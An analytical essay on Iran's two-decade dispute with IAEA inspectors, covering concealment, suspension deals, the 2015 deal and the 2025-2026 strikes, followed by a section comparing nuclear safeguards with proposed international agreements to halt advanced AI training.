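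Building Natanz did not by itself break Iran's agreement with the IAEA, because until that month the agreement required Iran to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material entered it. But Iran had imported 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds in 1991 without reporting them, and admitted this only after China, the supplier, had told the IAEA. Iran also insisted that it had designed its centrifuges from published sources and computer simulations without ever testing one with uranium, which the IAEA's experts thought was impossible.

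### Kalaye, Lavizan-Shian and Parchin

The inspectors wanted to check Iran's account at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran, where Iran admitted making centrifuge parts. In February 2003 Iran refused them entry, saying that only the Additional Protocol, which it had not signed, required such visits. This objection would have been fair if the workshop had only made parts, as Iran claimed, because the standard safeguards agreement does not count such a workshop as a nuclear facility. Iran showed the inspectors some of the rooms in March and the rest in May, but did not let them take samples until August. By then workers had moved the equipment to another company's premises and refitted part of the building. Iran said it was turning a storage area into a laboratory, according to the IAEA's August 2003 report.

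The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's November 2003 report. On 21 October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. It had previously told inspectors that the missing 1.9 kg of gas had escaped through leaking valves.

Some of the particles were more suspicious because their uranium was enriched to as much as 70%, while Iran said it had never gone beyond 1.2%. Iran blamed contaminated centrifuge parts bought through a smuggling network. After taking about 300 samples, the agency reported in November 2004 that the evidence tended to support this explanation. The agency could not be sure, partly because the refit had prevented inspectors from sampling the workshop with the equipment in place.

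Iran let inspectors into Lavizan-Shian, a defense research site in Tehran, within weeks of their request, but the buildings were already gone. Satellite photographs described in Gulf News' *No sign of nuke work at suspect Iran site* showed that Iran had razed the whole site between August 2003 and May 2004. Iran said the city had reclaimed the land after a dispute with the defense ministry, and produced supporting documents. The inspectors took soil and plant samples in late June 2004 and found no nuclear material. They said the demolition would have made any such material very hard to detect, and that they could no longer tell what the buildings had been used for.

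The longest delay was at Parchin, a military complex southeast of Tehran where Iran makes explosives. The agency first asked to see it in 2004, and in 2005 Iran admitted inspectors to some of the buildings, where they found nothing suspicious. The agency later received information that a different building held a large steel chamber suitable for testing the explosives that set off a nuclear weapon. It asked to visit that building in early 2012, and Iran refused for more than three and a half years. Meanwhile, satellites photographed crews demolishing nearby structures, removing soil and laying asphalt.

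In September 2015 Iranian staff took samples there themselves, under procedures the agency monitored. Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, walked through the building and found it empty and recently refurbished. The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to prove anything. The agency rejected Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals, but it could not establish what had happened there.

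Six months of delay did not protect Iran at Kalaye, because uranium particles are hard to remove. Delay is much more useful for hiding weapons work that involves no uranium, such as explosives tests or warhead design. The agency also has less right to investigate such work, and acknowledged in 2004 that its legal authority was limited where there was no link to nuclear material.

### The suspension deals

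In September 2003 the IAEA's Board gave Iran until the end of October to account for its whole enrichment program. Hassan Rouhani took charge of the negotiations that fall and later became president. In a speech to fellow officials two years later, *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (Rouhani, 2005), he said that a complete account would reveal enough violations to send Iran to the UN Security Council, and an incomplete one would send it there for defying the Board. Iraq had faced a similar dilemma. Iran could not rely on concealment, because the agency already knew about most of the undeclared work. China and Russia had reported their sales to Iran, and the agency had obtained a student's dissertation that described one of the secret tests.

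Rouhani sought protection for Iran before it confessed. On 21 October the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany came to Tehran. Iran promised to give a full account, sign the Additional Protocol and suspend enrichment, and the ministers promised to resist American pressure for a referral. They kept that promise at the Board's November meeting. Rouhani said later that Iran had already decided to make these concessions with or without a deal, so it gave up nothing extra in return for the European promise.

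The two sides then argued for a year about what "suspend" meant. The table draws on the IAEA's reports.

| Date | What Iran said it would stop | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2003 | Work at Natanz, making feed material for enrichment, importing enrichment equipment | Making centrifuge parts and assembling machines |
| 24 February 2004 | Also assembling and testing centrifuges, and making parts as far as possible | Three private companies went on making parts; Iran tested its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan |
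| 23 June 2004 | Iran withdrew the February promise | Iran assembled 135 new rotors by October, for a total of 1,274 |
| 14 November 2004 | All enrichment work, including parts and conversion | The heavy water projects at Arak |

Isfahan was the main point of dispute. The plant there turns uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges enrich. In May 2004 the IAEA objected that large-scale tests would produce feed material, and Iran replied that it "has not, at any time, made any undertaking" not to produce it. Yet the agency had recorded exactly that commitment the previous November. Rouhani later wrote that "by creating a calm environment, we were able to complete the work in Isfahan". Some people took this as an admission that he had tricked the Europeans, a charge discussed by Jenkins (2013), in *Did Hassan Rohani Dupe Europe in 2003?*

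The charge is only partly right, because the suspension also delayed Iran. Iran had shut down its first linked group of 164 centrifuges in November 2003, and the agency used cameras and seals to confirm that the group was still idle in October 2004. Iran did not move to resume enrichment until January 2006. By then it had a working conversion plant and enough rotors for seven such groups, but it had given up about two years of experience running centrifuges.

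### From the finding to the referral

The November 2004 agreement, signed in Paris, was meant to lead to a permanent settlement. The Europeans wanted "objective guarantees" that the program was peaceful. For them this ultimately meant an end to enrichment, as Langenbach explains in a brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group. Iran refused, and on 8 August 2005 it restarted the plant at Isfahan.

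On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005). It cited the breaches that the agency had described in November 2003. The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 4 February 2006, after Iran had moved to resume enrichment. That vote was 27 to 3, with Russia and China in favour. Rouhani had wanted to avoid a referral while the United States was, in his words, "at the height of its pride" after invading Iraq. He got more than two years, during which the American occupation went badly and an attack on Iran became less likely.

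The next day Iran confirmed that it had ended its voluntary cooperation, including snap inspections (RFE/RL, *Iran Confirms End Of Voluntary Cooperation With IAEA*, 2006). Iran had signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and had applied it since then, but its parliament had never ratified it. The IAEA could still count uranium at declared sites, but it told its Board in a report that its knowledge of the current program was "diminishing" (reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2016).

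In July 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment and let the IAEA verify that it had done so. The Council imposed sanctions that December. The July order resembled the one it gave Iraq in 1991, but Iran had not lost a war. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said the country would not stop "even for one second". By November 2009 Natanz had 3,936 centrifuges enriching uranium and another 4,756 installed but not yet enriching.

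### Iran's legal case, and Fordow

Iran's main legal argument rested on the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the NPT. The article neither mentions nor excludes enrichment, and other parties without nuclear weapons, including Japan and Brazil, enrich uranium. Article IV also says that states must use this right in conformity with their promise not to seek weapons, and Iran had hidden its work for 18 years. Even so, its argument was reasonable until July 2006, when the Security Council's order bound Iran regardless of what the NPT allowed.

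Iran's second argument was about when a state must declare a new plant. The 180-day rule came from Code 3.1 of a technical annex to Iran's safeguards agreement. In February 2003 Iran accepted a modified version, which requires notice as soon as a state decides to build. The Board had introduced this version after the discoveries in Iraq. In March 2007, a day after the Security Council added more sanctions, Iran announced that it was going back to the old rule, as World Nuclear News' *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions* describes.

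Iran said that its parliament had never ratified the change. James Acton, a physicist writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2009), answered that no state asks its parliament to ratify arrangements of this kind. The lawyer Daniel Joyner argued that such arrangements might not be legally binding, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010). The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) said that Iran could not drop the modified code on its own. But the adviser found it difficult to call a return to the old rule a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because the agency had accepted that rule for 22 years.

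This dispute became important six months later, when Iran told the agency on 21 September 2009 that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the United States, Britain and France revealed that the plant was at Fordow, in a tunnel complex near Qom. Iran had probably learned that they knew about it. Iran told inspectors that it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build the plant as a backup in case someone bombed Natanz, and that the plant would start operating in 2011.

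If that was true, Iran had declared Fordow early under the old rule and about two years late under the modified one. But according to the IAEA's November 2009 report, satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Several governments told the agency that design work had begun in 2006. If Iran had decided to build the plant then, the modified code applied even by Iran's own account, and Iran had broken it. The agency judged Iran's silence inconsistent with its obligations in either case. Acton's argument is stronger, because a duty to report new plants gives little assurance if a state can cancel it by letter whenever it has a plant to hide.

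Fordow's size also aroused suspicion. It was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, and 3,000 of Iran's basic model can do roughly 2,500 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year. A year's fuel for the power reactor at Bushehr takes around 115,000 units, so Fordow would have taken more than 40 years to make it. A significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,400 units starting from natural uranium, which Fordow could do in a little over two years. Starting from the low-enriched uranium that Natanz was making, it takes about 1,500 units, or seven months, and by late 2009 Natanz had made enough low-enriched uranium for this.

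Iran's explanation was still plausible, since a small protected plant could have let it continue enriching uranium after an attack on Natanz like the one on Osirak. But a backup plant doesn't have to be kept secret from inspectors to serve that purpose.

### The access clock

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The deal cut Iran's installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium, and limited its stock to 300 kg of uranium compound enriched to no more than 3.67%. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1 again. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear-related sanctions.

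Parts of the deal were clearly a response to the previous 12 years. Inspectors would monitor Iran's enrichment plants continuously, with instruments that measured enrichment as it happened and seals that reported electronically. They would also monitor centrifuge rotor production for 20 years and uranium concentrate for 25, so that a second secret plant would need both uranium and machines from outside the monitored supply. For places that Iran had not declared, the deal set deadlines:

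| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The agency explains its concern and asks Iran to clarify | No limit |
| The agency requests access; Iran agrees or proposes another way to resolve the concern | 14 days |
| If they cannot agree, a commission of the eight parties decides what Iran should do, by consensus or five votes | 7 days |
| Iran carries out the decision | 3 days |
| If Iran refuses, another party can take the dispute to the commission, then to ministers | About 35 days |
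| The Security Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions lifted | 30 days |

The United States, the three European countries and the EU had five votes between them, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a request even by voting together. In the last step, known as snapback, the Security Council would vote on a resolution to *continue* sanctions relief, so a permanent member's veto would automatically restore the old sanctions instead of blocking them. Iran could therefore delay for 24 days before it was in breach, and for about three months before it lost the sanctions relief.

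Critics said that 24 days was long enough to clean up a site. Parchin suggests that they were right about weapons work without uranium, but Kalaye suggests that they were wrong about work with uranium, since inspectors still found particles there after Iran had had about six months to clean up. The 24-day clock did not start until the agency formally requested access, so Iran could still draw out the discussions before that. Snapback was also hard to use over access to a single building, because it would have ended the whole deal. No dispute over access is known to have gone to the commission before the United States left the deal in May 2018.

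### The 2015 assessment and the stolen archive

On the day of the deal, Iran and the IAEA also agreed on a schedule for settling the questions about past weapons work. The IAEA's resulting *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organization suitable for coordinating work on a nuclear explosive device. Some activities continued after 2003, but not as a coordinated effort. None of the work went beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

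In November 2003 the agency reported "no evidence" that Iran's undeclared nuclear activities were related to a weapons program. The agency later reported that an organized weapons effort had existed until about that time. Its inspectors had been asking about uranium, and much of the weapons work did not use any.

The Board closed its investigation in December 2015, even though Iran had not satisfactorily explained its activities at Parchin. The deal could not take effect until the schedule was complete, so everyone involved had a reason to accept an imperfect answer.

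In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took part of Iran's nuclear archive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the material on 30 April, saying it contained 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs. Iran called it a fabrication. The documents described a program called Amad to build five warheads of about ten kilotons each. This was more specific than anything the IAEA had published, and harder to describe as feasibility studies. The American physicist David Albright and colleagues studied some of the documents and found that the tunnels at Fordow were originally meant for making weapons-grade uranium under Amad. Their finding fits the satellite images from 2002 to 2004 much better than Iran's account does.

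The archive contained plans to close Amad in 2003 and move some of its scientists into work with a civilian explanation, while keeping other work secret. It did not show that the program had continued after that. The day after Netanyahu's presentation, the IAEA (2018) repeated its 2015 conclusions, and the documents broadly supported its account of the timing. They added more to what was known about Iran's intentions, since a state that has given up on a weapon for good has little reason to preserve the designs.

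### A weapons option or a bargaining position

One reading is that Iran delayed to protect a route to the bomb. Rouhani told his colleagues in 2005 that Iran needed "time to be able to act on our capability". Once it had mastered enrichment, he argued, the world would have to accept it, as the world had accepted Pakistan's bomb and Brazil's fuel cycle. He also said that Iran had never wanted a bomb, which is hard to believe given the archive. His description of the tactics is more credible, because he was explaining them to fellow officials.

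According to the other reading, Iran ended its organized weapons program in 2003, then used inspectors' access and the suspension of enrichment to bargain for the right to enrich. In an estimate published in 2007, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that the program had stopped in the fall of 2003. Iran also made concessions that would make little sense if the talks were only a cover. In December 2015 it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, nearly its whole stock, to Russia, and soon afterwards filled the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete.

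The second reading is more accurate for the years after 2003, but it does not explain Fordow, which Iran built in secret while it was supposedly bargaining. Most likely Iran stopped trying to build a bomb but kept the means to start again. When it bargained, it agreed to slow its program, give up some of its nuclear material and, reluctantly, give inspectors access, but it never agreed to give up enrichment permanently.

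Iran largely got what it wanted from this. When the Europeans first asked it to give up enrichment in 2003, it had fewer than 200 centrifuges, and in 2015 they agreed that it could keep running 5,060. But American and European sanctions cut its crude oil exports from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than 1 million in 2013. Rouhani said in 2005 that Iran's problems would have been far smaller if it had declared its plants at the start, and he called secrecy "the root of all problems".

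## Iran, 2018 to 2026: access withdrawn step by step

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal, and American sanctions returned later that year. Iran kept to the deal's limits for another year, then began exceeding them one after another in mid-2019. Inspectors still had enough access to observe this, but Iran began to withdraw that access in 2021. Between March and mid-November 2026, inspectors visited only one nuclear site in Iran, the power station at Bushehr.

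### Cameras, and uranium at undeclared sites

In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led the Amad weapons program, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20% and, unless sanctions were eased, to stop applying the Additional Protocol. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the protocol and modified Code 3.1. Inspectors could still visit declared plants, but they have not entered the workshops that make centrifuges since February 2021, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report. The agency therefore doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has.

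Cameras partly filled the gap for a while. Iran let them keep recording but held the recordings itself, and would hand them over only if sanctions ended. In 2021 Rafael Grossi told the Board that Iran was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to monitor its nuclear program by keeping inspectors from their equipment, according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organization. In June 2022, a day after the Board criticized it, Iran began removing 27 cameras. After a gap like this, inspectors can recount stored uranium, but they can't find out how many centrifuge rotors a factory made while nobody was filming it.

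The Board's criticism concerned particles of processed uranium that inspectors found at places Iran had never declared. One was a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, which Netanyahu had identified in a speech to the UN in 2018. The agency eventually concluded that Iran had stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment there from 2009 until 2018, then moved it somewhere unknown. It also concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Varamin and at Lavizan-Shian, which Iran razed before inspectors took samples there in 2004. Those samples showed nothing, so the demolition probably helped Iran delay the finding about Lavizan-Shian by about 20 years.

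Most of this work dated from before 2004. It still mattered in 2025 because the agency could not tell whether Iran had used up the uranium, mixed it with declared material, or kept it outside safeguards. Iran maintained that it had declared everything.

### The finding and the first strikes

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over these places. In its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the Board also accused Iran of "sanitizing locations".

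The Board made this finding of non-compliance in June 2025. Its resolution that month "finds" non-compliance, while the IAEA resolution of 10 June 2026 only "recalls" it. Arms Control Today nevertheless wrote in October 2026 that the Board had made the finding in June 2026, after Iran had kept inspectors out of its bombed sites. The date matters because Iran's foreign ministry says that the alleged non-compliance "stems from" the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The first of those attacks came the day after the finding.

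Iran responded to the finding by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for Fordow, the German broadcaster DW reported. On 12 June it told the agency that the new plant was at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the agency called off the visit. No inspector has seen the plant, and the agency doesn't know exactly where it is.

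The Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on the 22nd. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the two countries' attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The agency itself stopped inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn its staff for their safety. They could not simply return to work, because on 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decides that certain conditions have been met (IAEA, 2025).

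### 440.9 kilograms

Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% since April 2021, and no other state without nuclear weapons has done so. The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of it. At 25 kg of U-235 per significant quantity, the conversion takes two steps:

- 440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of U-235
- 264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

This agrees with Grossi's remark, reported in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (Liechtenstein, 2026), that Iran could make as many as 10 bombs from the stock if it decided to. Grossi added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

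The true figure would probably be a little lower. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) points out that a bomb made from 60% uranium is possible but would be large and unwieldy. Iran would therefore more likely enrich the stock to 90% first, which always leaves some U-235 behind. If the leftover uranium were still 20% U-235, Iran would end up with about 252 kg of weapons-grade uranium, or roughly nine significant quantities.

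That last step, from 60% to weapons-grade uranium, takes only about 60 separative work units for one significant quantity, compared with 5,400 when starting from natural uranium. In principle, 75 of Iran's most basic centrifuges could do those 60 units of work in a year. Davenport thinks some centrifuges probably survived the strikes, possibly at the Isfahan plant.

Before the war, the agency knew the size of this stock very well. Its inspectors had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' operating records. Those 8 kg contain less than 5 kg of U-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. Since the war began, the agency has verified none of the stock. At the end of July 2025 it told Iran that a check was already overdue under the agency's one-month detection goal.

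Iran has not said what happened to the uranium. Before the strikes, Iran stored some of it as uranium hexafluoride in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic around the tunnel entrance. But satellite images can't show what a truck is carrying, and in solid form the entire stock enriched to 60% would take up only about 130 liters, less than a bathtub holds.

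### Cairo and snapback

In late August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions, an option that was due to expire in October. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. It covered every declared site, including the bombed ones, and Iran promised a report on the damaged plants and the material in them. The Europeans did not think this was enough. On 19 September the Security Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Only four members supported it, so no veto was needed, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. The Council's old order to suspend all enrichment and let the agency verify the suspension also returned. Iran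 called the measures "null and void", and Russia and China also rejected them.

Snapback worked as designed but did nothing to restore inspection. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. That October and November, Iran still allowed ten inspections at Bushehr and at undamaged sites in Tehran, but none at a bombed site. On 20 November the Board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran formally terminated the agreement the same day.

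By Davenport's account, Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement even before canceling it. The ten inspections were all at places where the agency had no urgent questions. Both points weaken the case against the Europeans, though critics can reasonably argue that Europe gave up a working arrangement for sanctions that added little to the American ones.

### The second war

American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi there to advise on verification. Technical talks were to follow in Vienna the next week, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the world's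 oil.

On 28 March a member of Iran's parliament, Malek Shariati, introduced a bill to leave the NPT. The day before, Ebrahim Rezaei, spokesman for the parliament's national security commission, had said the treaty "has had no benefit for us" (Flatoff 2026, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*). Parliament was not meeting in person because of the war. Even if it passed the bill, the Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, could veto it. Iran sent five working papers to the treaty's review conference that spring, which suggests it was not preparing to leave.

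Iran has a much better case for leaving the treaty under Article X than North Korea had, because two states have bombed its safeguarded nuclear plants. But Iran can leave only once, and it would then lose its best argument against further attacks, that it is a treaty member with a peaceful program. It has more leverage while it stays and can still threaten to leave. In November 2026 its foreign ministry said Iran would honor the treaty as long as it remained a party, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026).

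A ceasefire began on 8 April but did not hold completely. On 18 June the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war. Its 14 points were mostly agreements in principle, and it gave the governments 60 days to negotiate over the nuclear program and sanctions. Within a week, Grossi said that inspections would go ahead and that he was working on the arrangements, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

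Iran did not accept that the memorandum opened its bombed sites to inspectors. In August its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said inspectors could not enter them without an approved protocol for wartime inspections, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. By then the interim ceasefire agreement had collapsed, according to Reuters' *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026), and the 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal.

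On 13 November, the agency told the Board that it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In Vienna on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that they were blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

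Neither side has moved much since. In early December Araghchi called the June memorandum an "available basis" for talks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), while an Iranian naval commander said that the Strait of Hormuz remained closed. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that Araghchi also said Iran was ready for either war or diplomacy and the choice was up to the United States. Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad in 2015. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has ruled out doing so now.

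### Can inspection be unconditional under attack?

Iran told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi replied that Iran's cooperation could not depend on the removal of "perceived threats".

Danger to inspectors does not explain Iran's refusals in quieter months, though it was real during the bombing, when the agency withdrew its own staff. In early June 2026, Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr plant even though an attack that spring had damaged a structure about 350 meters from the reactor. Danger also doesn't explain why Iran has sent no written report on its uranium, since the agency could read one without visiting a bombed site.

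Iran's reference to its "essential security considerations" points to a better argument. The Board has asked Iran to report where the uranium is, and the United States sits on the Board. By complying, Iran would tell a government that has bombed it in two successive years where to find its most valuable nuclear material. The agency has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account, and Iran could at least have reported how much uranium survived without saying where it was. But inspectors could not verify the stock without learning its location.

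Iran has also kept changing its conditions. In February 2026 it wanted the threats to end, and in August it wanted a wartime protocol. In September Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Eslami said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while it was unwilling to condemn the attacks. Each condition has some merit, but a government that changes its conditions every few months is delaying.

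The Western governments argue that safeguards are a legal duty. Farrey (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, a statement for the four governments, accepts that the fighting has affected inspections but says no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out. The governments are right about the law, since the safeguards agreement has no exception for war and a state that finds the treaty intolerable can give notice and leave.

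One of the four, the United States, did much of the bombing, which creates a difficulty for them. Britain, France and Germany have pointed out that they took no part, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026). The IAEA's General Conference has called armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of the UN Charter, in resolutions that Grossi cited on the first day of the 2025 attacks. Yet the Board's resolution of June 2026 lists Iran's failures at length and does not mention the attacks.

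Russia and China opposed Iran's critics in all four of these votes, joined by Burkina Faso in the first and Niger in the other three.

| Board resolution | For–against–abstaining | Main decision | Iran's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Found non-compliance | Announced a new enrichment plant |
| 20 November 2025 | 19–3–12 | Demanded an account of the uranium | Ended the Cairo agreement |
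| 10 June 2026 | 21–3–10 | Recalled the finding and repeated the demand | Admitted no inspectors anywhere that summer |
| 9 September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Offered verification only as part of a wider deal |

Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement on the day of the last vote that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicizing a technical matter. The legal objection is weak, because the IAEA's Statute provides for such a report, and in June 2025 the Board left only the report's timing and content to be decided later.

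The charge of politics is stronger. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four governments themselves said that reporting was mandatory but that the Board had put it off at meeting after meeting to give Iran more time. If reporting was mandatory, delaying it was a political choice, though one that favored Iran. Russia and China supported the 2006 referral, and the Security Council then imposed sanctions. They opposed the 2026 referral, so it is unlikely to lead to anything.

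### What other governments may have learned

Iran admitted inspectors for decades and its nuclear sites were bombed anyway, while North Korea expelled them, built a weapon and has not been attacked. Rezaei's complaint that the treaty brought Iran no benefit will sound plausible to any government that fears the United States or Israel. Inspection reports also made public how much uranium Iran had and how highly enriched it was.

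But the comparison leaves out Iran's uranium. Japan and Brazil also enrich uranium under safeguards, and nobody has bombed them. Iran, however, had accumulated a stock with no convincing civilian use and spent more than 20 years giving inspectors incomplete answers. A state that accepts full inspection and stays well away from weapons-grade material has little to fear from this precedent. The agency's dealings with Syria also show that old disputes can end. In September 2026 Britain praised the agency for helping to resolve questions that had been open for 15 years, although they were resolved only after the Assad government fell (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*).

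The first attack began on the day inspectors were due at Isfahan, two days before another planned round of talks between the United States and Iran. The second came two days after negotiators had met in Geneva. A government in Iran's position could conclude from this timing that talking to the United States and admitting inspectors would not even postpone an attack. Pauly's point about Iraq applies here too, since a state has little reason to give way if it expects to be punished regardless.

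The lesson probably depends on how close a state already is to a bomb. A state with no weapons work to hide can still protect itself by accepting inspection, and gives up little by doing so. But for a state that is close, Iran's experience makes partial cooperation look like the most dangerous course, because it gave Iran's enemies good information about its program without convincing them that the program was peaceful. Such a state could disclose everything, as the treaty intends, or it could hide more and move faster.

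The strikes also left the attackers knowing less about Iran's uranium. On 12 June 2025 the agency could account for nearly all of the uranium Iran had enriched to 60%. In November 2026, Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) listed that uranium and the inspectors' lack of access among the main obstacles to a deal. By then no inspector had seen the stock for 17 months, and the United States was bargaining over it and considering another attack because of it.

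## AI, 2023 to 2026: proposals for a halt, and how governments have answered outside demands

Iran has argued with inspectors for more than 20 years about a treaty it signed. AI has no such treaty, only proposals for one and a few recent disputes in which a government tried to restrict an AI system or complained about what the system had done. Most of these disputes involve companies, so they are indirect evidence of how a state would respond to a demand to halt an AI system.

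### From an "IAEA for AI" to a draft agreement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, asked AI labs in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop. No leading lab announced a pause. In May three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency's inspectors would audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the idea in June but pointed out that only member states could create such an agency.

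The 2023 proposals described the inspectors without settling what states would promise, as the NPT does for the IAEA. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, supplied the missing text in November 2025. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

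- Above 10^24 operations, training is banned.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Below 10^22, training is free.
- Further training of models that already exist is banned above 10^23.

The limit of 10^24 operations was a third of the roughly 3 × 10^24 already used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time. MIRI set the limit low because training methods improve. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips.

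To enforce the limits, the proposal would require every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days. A hobbyist could stay outside the system, but someone trying to cheat with only 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. If inspectors could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

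The table compares the draft with the nuclear rules it is partly modeled on.

| | NPT and IAEA | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges compliance | A Board of 35 states, by vote | A council of the United States and China, by consensus |
| Access to a suspected site | Special inspection, in agreement with the state | Within 24 hours, if the whole council approves; at most 20 a year in one country |
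| Notice to leave | Three months | Twelve months |
| What a leaving state keeps | Its nuclear plants | No large group of AI chips and no advanced chipmaking equipment |
| States that never join | No general duty to accept inspection | No AI chips from members, and exposure to the same enforcement |
| Use of force | Left to the UN Security Council | Open to any member with "credible evidence" |

The rule on suspected sites in MIRI's draft has a serious flaw. The council begins with only two members, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The voting rules of the 2015 Iran deal avoided this problem. Under the draft, members could use force without the council's prior approval, so a member that suspected a secret American or Chinese project could find it easier to justify sabotaging the site than to get inspectors into it.

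The draft would also permit "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" at sites that matter to national security. MIRI included this provision to make the agreement acceptable to militaries and intelligence agencies. It may well be necessary for that purpose, but a government would probably keep its most valuable system at such a site. The draft also mostly concerns training. MIRI concedes that if a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to control how it ran as well, which would take more intrusive measures. A demand to halt a named system would usually require this control over a model that already exists.

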